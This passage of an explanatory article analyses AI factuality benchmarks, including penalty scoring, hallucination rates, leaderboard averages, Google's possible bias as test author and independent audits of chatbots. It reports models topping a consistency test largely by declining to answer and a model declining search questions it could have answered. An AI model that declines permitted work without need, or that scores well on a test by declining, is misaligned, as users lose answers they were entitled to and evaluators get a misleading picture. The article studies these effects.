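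Sorting answers into correct, wrong and declined is also rather crude. "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1949" is more useful than "I don't know" and less misleading than a bare "1949", but it normally gets the same mark as the bare date. Kalai and colleagues would like future scoring to account for such wording, which would probably require a judge model to estimate how much confidence a phrase expresses.

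### The FACTS memory scores with a penalty

FACTS ranks models by accuracy, but Cheng and colleagues publish enough figures to calculate the effect of penalizing wrong answers. The scores below are calculated from those figures and do not appear in the FACTS paper. Each is the published accuracy minus either one or three times the percentage of questions answered wrong. The few answers that the judge couldn't grade count as wrong. The ranks are among all 15 models.

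| Model | Accuracy (rank) | One point lost per error (rank) | Three points lost per error (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 (1) | 54.2 (1) | 9.8 (1) |
| Grok 4 | 58.5 (3) | 24.9 (3) | −42.3 (5) |
| o3 | 57.0 (4) | 15.9 (5) | −66.3 (6) |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 (5) | 24.7 (4) | −37.3 (3) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 (8) | −3.7 (9) | −77.5 (7) |
| o4-mini | 20.4 (12) | −48.7 (14) | −186.9 (14) |
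| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 (14) | −0.4 (7) | −33.2 (2) |

When models lose one point per error, GPT-5 overtakes o3 and leads it by almost nine points. GPT-5 mini climbs from 14th place to seventh, and to second when the penalty is three points. Gemini 3 Pro stays first throughout because it answers so many more questions correctly than the others.

GPT-5 mini's rise is less impressive than it looks. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0, which beats GPT-5 mini and eight other models with a one-point penalty for each error, and every model except Gemini 3 Pro with a three-point penalty.

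The scores are also harsh for two reasons that have little to do with honesty. Models tend to get these questions wrong, since five other models had already failed every one. And nobody told the 15 models that errors would lower their scores. If they had been told, most would probably have declined to answer more often and scored higher.

### The Omniscience Index

AA-Omniscience, the test of professional knowledge by Artificial Analysis, has had a penalty from the start. Its main score is the Omniscience Index, which Jackson and colleagues define as

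index = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions.

The index runs from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero. An error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, so answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%. The instructions convey this roughly by telling models to answer only if they are confident.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

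hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly.

The denominator of this fraction includes wrong answers, partly correct answers and refusals, so the rate estimates how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Gemini 3 Pro's results show why the definition of hallucination rate matters. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) gives the model's rate as 88%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that it answered 54% of the questions correctly, and the 88% applies only to the other 46%. It therefore answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly, not 88%. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives roughly the index of 13 that put it in first place in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

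The same calculation works for other models from late 2025. The last two columns of the table are calculated from rounded figures, so the index can differ from the published one by about a point.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 14 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
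| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 scored about 10 points lower because it gave more wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 and still scored higher. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may suit systems with tools, because it can detect when it can't answer a question and pass it to a search engine. For someone with no other source of information, GPT-5's extra correct answers might be worth the risk, but only if the person had some way to spot the wrong ones.

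### A hallucination rate that rises as a model learns

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model gives no more false answers, and this flaw matters more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is the 10 wrong answers divided by the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 10 ÷ 30, or 33%.

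Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 of the benchmark, where Artificial Analysis calls the index the Net Score, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between these figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, 12%, so its hallucination rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower rate a year earlier but answered 31% of the questions wrongly. The questions have changed since then, so the two models aren't strictly comparable, but the hallucination rate alone would mislead a user about both.

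The scores have risen sharply in a year. Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero on the index, and the best scored 13. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places, at three different settings, with scores from 64 to 67.

Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% on the older questions, so Google has evidently made its models much more willing to decline. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, though it is a very small model that can't have stored much professional knowledge. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. A low rate shows that a model seldom guesses when it lacks the answer, but such a model may still answer few questions correctly.

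Artificial Analysis also uses both measures in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 points out of 100, and a low hallucination rate adds up to 5 more. Separate scores let readers see which one a model is good at, but adding them together can give very different models the same total. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for never hallucinating, the same total as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

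A model may even lose points by learning. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of them ones it now declines, its accuracy would rise to 80% and its hallucination rate from 57% to 60%. By these weights, its contribution to the Intelligence Index would fall slightly, from 10.04 points to 10.00. The Net Score doesn't have this problem, since every new correct answer raises it.

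### Scoring without a fixed threshold

The Net Score still assumes that an error cancels exactly one correct answer, which is too strict for some uses and too lenient for others. Artificial Analysis (2026) avoids choosing a threshold in the Decision Index, its ranking of decision models. These models make a choice, such as how to classify a document, and report how confident they are. A company typically acts on the choice if the confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the case to a person or a more capable model.

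The score for each question is

score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²),

where p is the model's stated probability and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 90% sure gets 99.5 points if it is right and 9.5 if it is wrong. A model that is 50% sure gets 87.5 or 37.5. Overconfidence is expensive, but so is false modesty about a correct answer.

The formula looks arbitrary, but it is closely related to the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. In the version of the rule they used for their experiment, a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and declining earns t, which gives a model the same reasons to answer or decline as a penalty does. A model with confidence p should answer at every threshold below p and decline at every threshold above it. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

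p × c + (1 − p²) ÷ 2,

and 100 times this is exactly the Decision Score. So instead of deciding how bad an error is, Artificial Analysis averages over every possible view of the matter.

This can change which model looks better. In one test of document processing, Clef handled 36% of the documents without a mistake and Celeris-1.1 Decision handled 24%. Their Decision Scores were the same because Celeris identified more accurately which documents it had got right.

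The method needs a probability for every answer, which limits its use for chatbots because they normally reply in prose without giving a number. Developers could ask for one, but SimpleQA found that the percentages models state are consistently too high. The method would at least penalise this overconfidence.

### When a model declines too much

A penalty for errors creates the opposite incentive, to decline whenever there is any doubt. Jackson and colleagues calculated that a model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would have ranked fourth of the 36 models they first tested. They considered this a minor problem because no real model came close to declining every question. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

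Excessive caution has since affected a ranking. One part of the Decision Index tests whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded, for example with the options in a different order. Mammoth 27B scored 96 and chose the same answer 99% of the time. Artificial Analysis attributes the lead held by this model and a smaller one from the same family to how often they decline to answer. A model that answers "I don't know" to every version of a question is perfectly consistent. In two other parts of the index, Artificial Analysis now rotates the "I don't know" option through ten different wordings, which should make it harder for a model to do well just by recognising a familiar phrase.

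A model that often declines to answer isn't necessarily too cautious. GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the FACTS memory questions, but only half of the answers it gave were right. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, it should probably have declined even more. Judging whether a model is too cautious requires knowing how many of the declined questions it would have got right, which the usual scores don't measure.

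Researchers can make a model guess to see how often it would have been right on the questions it declined. The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues allows a rough estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Without special instructions, the model answered 37% of the questions correctly and about 30% wrongly, and declined the remaining third. With an instruction in the question to always give its best guess, it answered 46% correctly. If its other answers stayed the same, about a quarter of the forced guesses were right. Declining was therefore sensible for most users, since guessing would have given them about three wrong answers for every right one, though someone brainstorming for a quiz might prefer the guesses.

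Declining to answer is harder to justify when a model can look things up. On the FACTS search questions, Claude 4.1 Opus declined 27% and was right on 89% of the rest. Gemini 3 Pro had the same search tool, declined only 4% and was right on 88% of the rest. Gemini answered 84% of all the questions correctly, so it must have been right on at least about 40% of the ones Claude declined. Claude may have searched badly or stopped too early, but either way, another search would often have served the user better than "I don't know".

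## What does one overall factuality score tell you?

The FACTS leaderboard ranks models by the FACTS Score, which is the plain average of a model's accuracy in the four settings. Gemini 3 Pro came first in December 2025. It scored 69.0% on documents, 46.1% on images, 76.4% on memory and 83.8% on search, so its FACTS Score was

(69.0 + 46.1 + 76.4 + 83.8) ÷ 4 = 68.8.

The overall score is mainly a quick way to compare models, and it works better for the top three places than for the middle of the table. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 68.8% doesn't mean that 68.8% of what it tells users is true, because many of the questions are much harder than ordinary ones, and few people divide their use equally between documents, photos, searches and questions with search switched off.

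### Similar averages, different models

The table shows how eight of the 15 models ranked in each setting. The last column gives their ranks by average accuracy with memory left out. All the ranks are calculated from the accuracies that Cheng and colleagues published.

| Model | FACTS Score (rank) | Documents | Images | Memory | Search | Overall without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 (1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
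| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 (2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 (3) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 (4) | 10 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 52.0 (5) | 14 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 (6) | 5 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 (8) | 2 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 (12) | 7 | 5 | 14 | 7 | 6 |

The FACTS Scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are less than two points apart, but which one is better depends on the task. Flash scored 69.9% on documents and o3 36.2%, while on memory o3 scored 57.1% and Flash 30.7%. Flash is clearly the better choice for a lawyer who wants summaries of contracts, and o3 for someone who asks obscure questions with search switched off.

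Memory affects the ranking most because the models' scores differ most there. The best and worst memory scores are 61 points apart, compared with 45 points for documents, 29 for images and 24 for search. Grok 4, for example, finished 2.3 points ahead of Claude 4.5 Opus overall. Its 28-point lead on memory alone would put it 7.0 points ahead in the average, but Claude did better on the other three settings combined, which narrowed the gap by 4.7 points. With memory excluded from the average, Grok 4 falls from fourth place to eighth, and Claude rises from sixth to fourth.

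The top of the table is more stable. Whichever setting is left out, Gemini 3 Pro stays first, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro take the next two places in some order.

That order is too close to call. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is 62.1 and GPT-5's is 61.8. Cheng and colleagues publish a margin of error for each setting but not for the average. If the errors in the four settings are independent, the margin for the average is

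√(m₁² + m₂² + m₃² + m₄²) ÷ 4,

where each m is the margin in one setting. This comes to about 1.2 points for each model and 1.7 points for the difference between them, far more than the actual difference of 0.3. The same goes for much of the middle of the table, where the models in sixth to ninth place are within two points of each other.

These margins cover only chance in which questions are in the test, not mistakes by the judges or in the reporting. For instance, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's search score is 74.5% in the paper's main table but 69.8% in its detailed one. With the lower figure, the model's FACTS Score would fall from 49.1 to 47.9, though it would still be in tenth place.

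### Why 70% in one setting isn't better than 40% in another

The 15 models averaged 69.5% on search and 40.1% on memory. Chatbots are probably much more factual when they can search, but these two averages aren't good evidence for that. The questions are different, and the people who built the tests largely decided how hard each test would be.

For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that any of five open-weight models could answer. Suppose they had started with 10,000 questions, and a chatbot could answer 8,000 of them. If this removed 7,500 questions, including 7,200 that the chatbot could answer, it could answer only 800 of the remaining 2,500. It would score 32%, although it could answer 80% of the original questions. With weaker models as the filter, the same chatbot would have scored higher.

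Every search question had to be one that Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't answer from memory, and some also had to be too hard for a Gemini model that could search. Cheng and colleagues don't report filtering the image questions or document tasks by whether a model failed them.

The graders also differ in strictness. Matching a reference answer is much easier than writing a long answer with no unsupported claims, so a model could be equally careful in all four settings and still get very different scores.

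Ranks are somewhat safer to compare than percentages, because all models in a setting get the same questions and grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on documents but 13th on search, which suggests that it is relatively weak at searching. But a filter can disadvantage some models more than others, so even ranks aren't completely comparable.

### How to measure what search adds

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on memory and 73.2% on search. The 42.6-point difference doesn't measure how much search helps Claude, because the two scores come from different questions.

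A proper experiment would give the model each question twice, once with the search tool and once without, using the same instructions and grader both times. Each question would fall into one of four groups: right both times, right only with search, right only without it, or wrong both times. The benefit of search is the share of questions right only with search minus the share right only without it. Both shares are worth publishing, because a model that gains 50 questions with search and loses 10 has the same net benefit as one that gains 40 and loses none, but the first sometimes replaces a correct answer from memory with a wrong one from a bad web page.

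The questions in FACTS Search are a poor choice for this experiment because they exclude any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory. Flash would score close to zero with search off, so search would appear to add almost 60 points. Search would also appear to help other models more than it really does, though to a lesser extent, if they tend to know the same facts as Flash. A fair test needs questions that weren't filtered by whether a model could answer them from memory.

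Existing comparisons of this kind give different results. Search added only eight points for older Gemini models on the two-step Wikipedia questions, but it halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard. The benefit evidently depends a lot on the questions. It would probably be very large on the FACTS memory questions, since Wikipedia contains all the answers.

### Google as author, judge and competitor

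Google's researchers designed the suite, and Google's models helped to write, filter and grade the questions. Google also owns Kaggle, which runs the tests, and the Gemini team provided support and access to models. Google's models took the first two places. None of this shows that anyone cheated, but it's a good reason to check in which direction each step might bias the results.

Some of the filters put Gemini at a disadvantage. Almost a third of the search questions were included only if an older Gemini model failed to answer them correctly even with search. If newer Gemini models share some of the older ones' tendencies, such as how they word a query, these questions would be unusually hard for them. Two of the three Gemini models did badly on search, finishing 13th and last. But GPT-5.1 finished between them, and no GPT model was used as a filter, so the filters may not be the main reason.

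Other steps may favour Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the provisional answers for the memory test, and people later discarded questions that needed more than a simple correction. The final set therefore favours questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro can answer when it searches, and the model may also be able to answer more of them from memory. Gemini also wrote some of the search questions, perhaps in a style that Gemini models follow more easily.

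The five open-weight models that filtered the memory questions could bias the results for or against Gemini, but Cheng and colleagues don't name them. If one was from Gemma, Google's open-weight family, the filter would have removed facts that Google's models tend to know. If none was, Gemini had an advantage over models from any company whose open-weight model was used in the filter.

Gemini models also do much of the grading. Suppose favouritism in grading added four points to a Gemini model's accuracy in every setting, about as much as GPT-4o seems to have favoured itself in the first document test. The model's FACTS Score would also rise by four points. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by seven points, so this bias alone wouldn't explain its first place. It could easily explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.

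The overall score also depends on which tests are averaged. Without memory, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 7.0 points to 2.5. Google may have included memory for reasons other than helping Gemini, since closed-book tests are common and its researchers had worked on one before. But any weights a company chooses for an overall score will suit some models better than others.

The safeguards are better than those of many company benchmarks. People checked the memory and search questions, all models search with Brave instead of Google, and OpenAI's GPT-5 gives half of the grades on the document test. On the memory test, a mixed panel of judges gave the same ranking. Google also published unfavorable results, such as Gemini 3 Pro scoring lower on documents than its predecessor.

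Google's later tests follow the same pattern. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a rival's model leads Google's consistency test, *Humanity's First Exam*, with 92.4%.

Outsiders can check part of the FACTS results, because Google published almost half of the questions. A researcher could run the leading models on these and have a model from another company, such as Anthropic, grade the answers. This would test for bias in the judges but not in the choice of questions. The best evidence about bias in the questions comes from a test that somebody else designed. On AA-Omniscience, whose questions GPT-5 wrote, Gemini 3 Pro was also far more accurate than GPT-5, so it was almost certainly good at answering from memory.

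### The leaderboard in 2026

In late March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the overall ranking with a score of 67.7, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), but no model led in every category.

| Setting | Leader in December 2025 | Leader in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% | GPT-5.2, 76.2% |
| Images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.9% |
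| Memory | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 78.9% |
| Search | Gemini 3 Pro, 83.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 85.6% |
| FACTS Score | Gemini 3 Pro, 68.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 67.7 |

The new leader in the last row scored lower than the old one, Gemini 3 Pro, whose 68.8 would still have been enough for first place. Kaggle may have retested Gemini 3 Pro or taken it off the list, or the newsletter may have missed it.

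The average also hides what changed between the two models. If the FACTS Score is still a plain average, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's four scores add up to 4 × 67.71 = 270.8 points. Subtracting its search and memory scores leaves 106.4 points for documents and images together, compared with 115.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. So the newer model gained about four points on search and memory combined but lost almost nine on documents and images. A user who switched to it for work with documents or photos may have got worse answers, even though it is at the top of the leaderboard.

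By March, none of the 21 models on the image leaderboard had beaten the score that Gemini 2.5 Pro got in December.

These rankings are now of limited use for choosing a chatbot, because Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra, which lead several newer tests, all came out after March 2026.

### Do the scores predict errors in ordinary use?

A benchmark could be fair to every model and still be a poor guide to how often people get wrong answers. Unlike many everyday questions, the FACTS questions each have one correct answer that shouldn't change soon.

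Full Fact's daily questions to chatbots were of this other kind, and it published the first results in October 2026. It tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. If every model answered all 22 questions every day for ten weeks, that would make about 7,700 answers. Full Fact's staff scored responses on five criteria: whether the claims were correct, whether the chatbot was open about its sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, whether the answer stayed the same, and whether it treated civic questions fairly.

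The results were better than the word "fail" in Disrupts' headline suggests. No model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Another weakness, besides outdated answers, was that several models gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. This is like telling someone in Wales that they have to pay for a prescription, which is true only in England. FACTS would probably not detect this kind of error, because its makers remove short questions that don't have a single correct answer.

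Some answers also changed from one day to the next, which is why Full Fact called its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. In one case a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

An ordinary accuracy score doesn't show whether a chatbot gets the same questions right each time. Two chatbots could each score 80% on 100 questions, but the first always gets the same 80 right, while the second has an 80% chance of getting any question right on any given day. After ten days, the first would have answered 80 questions correctly on all ten days, and the second only about 11 (0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.107). A user can learn which subjects to avoid with the first chatbot but not with the second.

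The Open Data Institute found a similar problem in CitizenQuery-UK, its test of how well models answer questions about British public services. Every model's results varied enormously, with a long tail of bad answers. Giving the models examples to follow made their answers shorter and less accurate.

Full Fact asked each question 70 times, so its audit is good evidence about consistency. It is weaker evidence about accuracy in general, because 22 questions can cover only a small part of what people ask.

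### A trial with breaking news

An earlier trial by Full Fact (2026) used fresh questions instead. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims they were checking, once just before publishing each article and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Most were about pictures and videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a fake picture of a Ryanair plane's window as real.

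Publishing a fact check often helped, but not always. Grok first invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its fact check, Grok corrected this error but then wrongly stated that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

Full Fact's list names the models behind each error, which allows a rough comparison with FACTS. Grok made 23 of the 33 errors before publication, alone or with other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10, ChatGPT nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro seven. (These counts come from the list and add up to more than 33 because models often made the same mistake.) Grok 4 ranks fourth overall in FACTS but 14th on images, and only the image ranking would lead a reader to expect so many errors. This suggests that the score for the relevant setting is a better guide than the average.

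Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best image score on the FACTS leaderboard but still accepted several fake pictures as real. This comparison is only suggestive, because Full Fact counted errors without saying how many answers were correct, and Cheng and colleagues don't list spotting fakes among the skills their image test covers.

Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used an API, a connection meant for software developers, rather than the products that most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. That criticism is fair, because a model that can't open a link has to answer without the image. Full Fact replied that it couldn't tell which version of a model people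 get in an app.

The objection that API results don't represent what users see applies equally to Google's FACTS leaderboard, which also tests models through APIs.

### Audits of the products people use

Several groups have tested finished chatbot products and found very different results. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots and search tools before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

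The FACTS search results suggest the opposite order for Claude and ChatGPT, because Claude 4.5 Opus gave slightly fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 in late 2025. The products tested in October 2026 probably ran newer models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. FACTS also tests search only on stable facts, while voting deadlines change with every election. A model that is good at finding the birth years of Olympic boxers may still pick last year's deadline from an old page.

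In Britain, the think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of the answers five AI services gave about elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. Some answers had the wrong election date, and one named a candidate who didn't exist. The rate is more than twice the American one, but Demos included Replika, a companion chatbot, and asked different questions, so British voters aren't necessarily getting worse information.

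The audits also differ on which product is best. Which?, the British consumer organisation, gave Perplexity the highest score in its test and ChatGPT the second lowest, with errors on topics such as the limit for tax-free savings. But ChatGPT had done fairly well on questions about American voting rules.

Chatbots sometimes handle false claims well. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

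Those summaries may reach more people than any chatbot. Google says its version, AI Overviews, has 2.5 billion users a month, and Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites that figure as a reason for independent testing. The FACTS results cover the models behind such products, but not the products themselves.

To find out how well FACTS predicts everyday errors, researchers would have to test the same versions of the models on both FACTS and everyday questions. They could collect a random sample of real questions, have people check the answers, and see whether models with higher FACTS scores made fewer mistakes. They would need more than five models, because with so few, one unusual model can determine the result. It would also help to compare each of the four scores with errors on the matching kind of question, since the Full Fact trial suggests that their average may be less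 useful than any of them.
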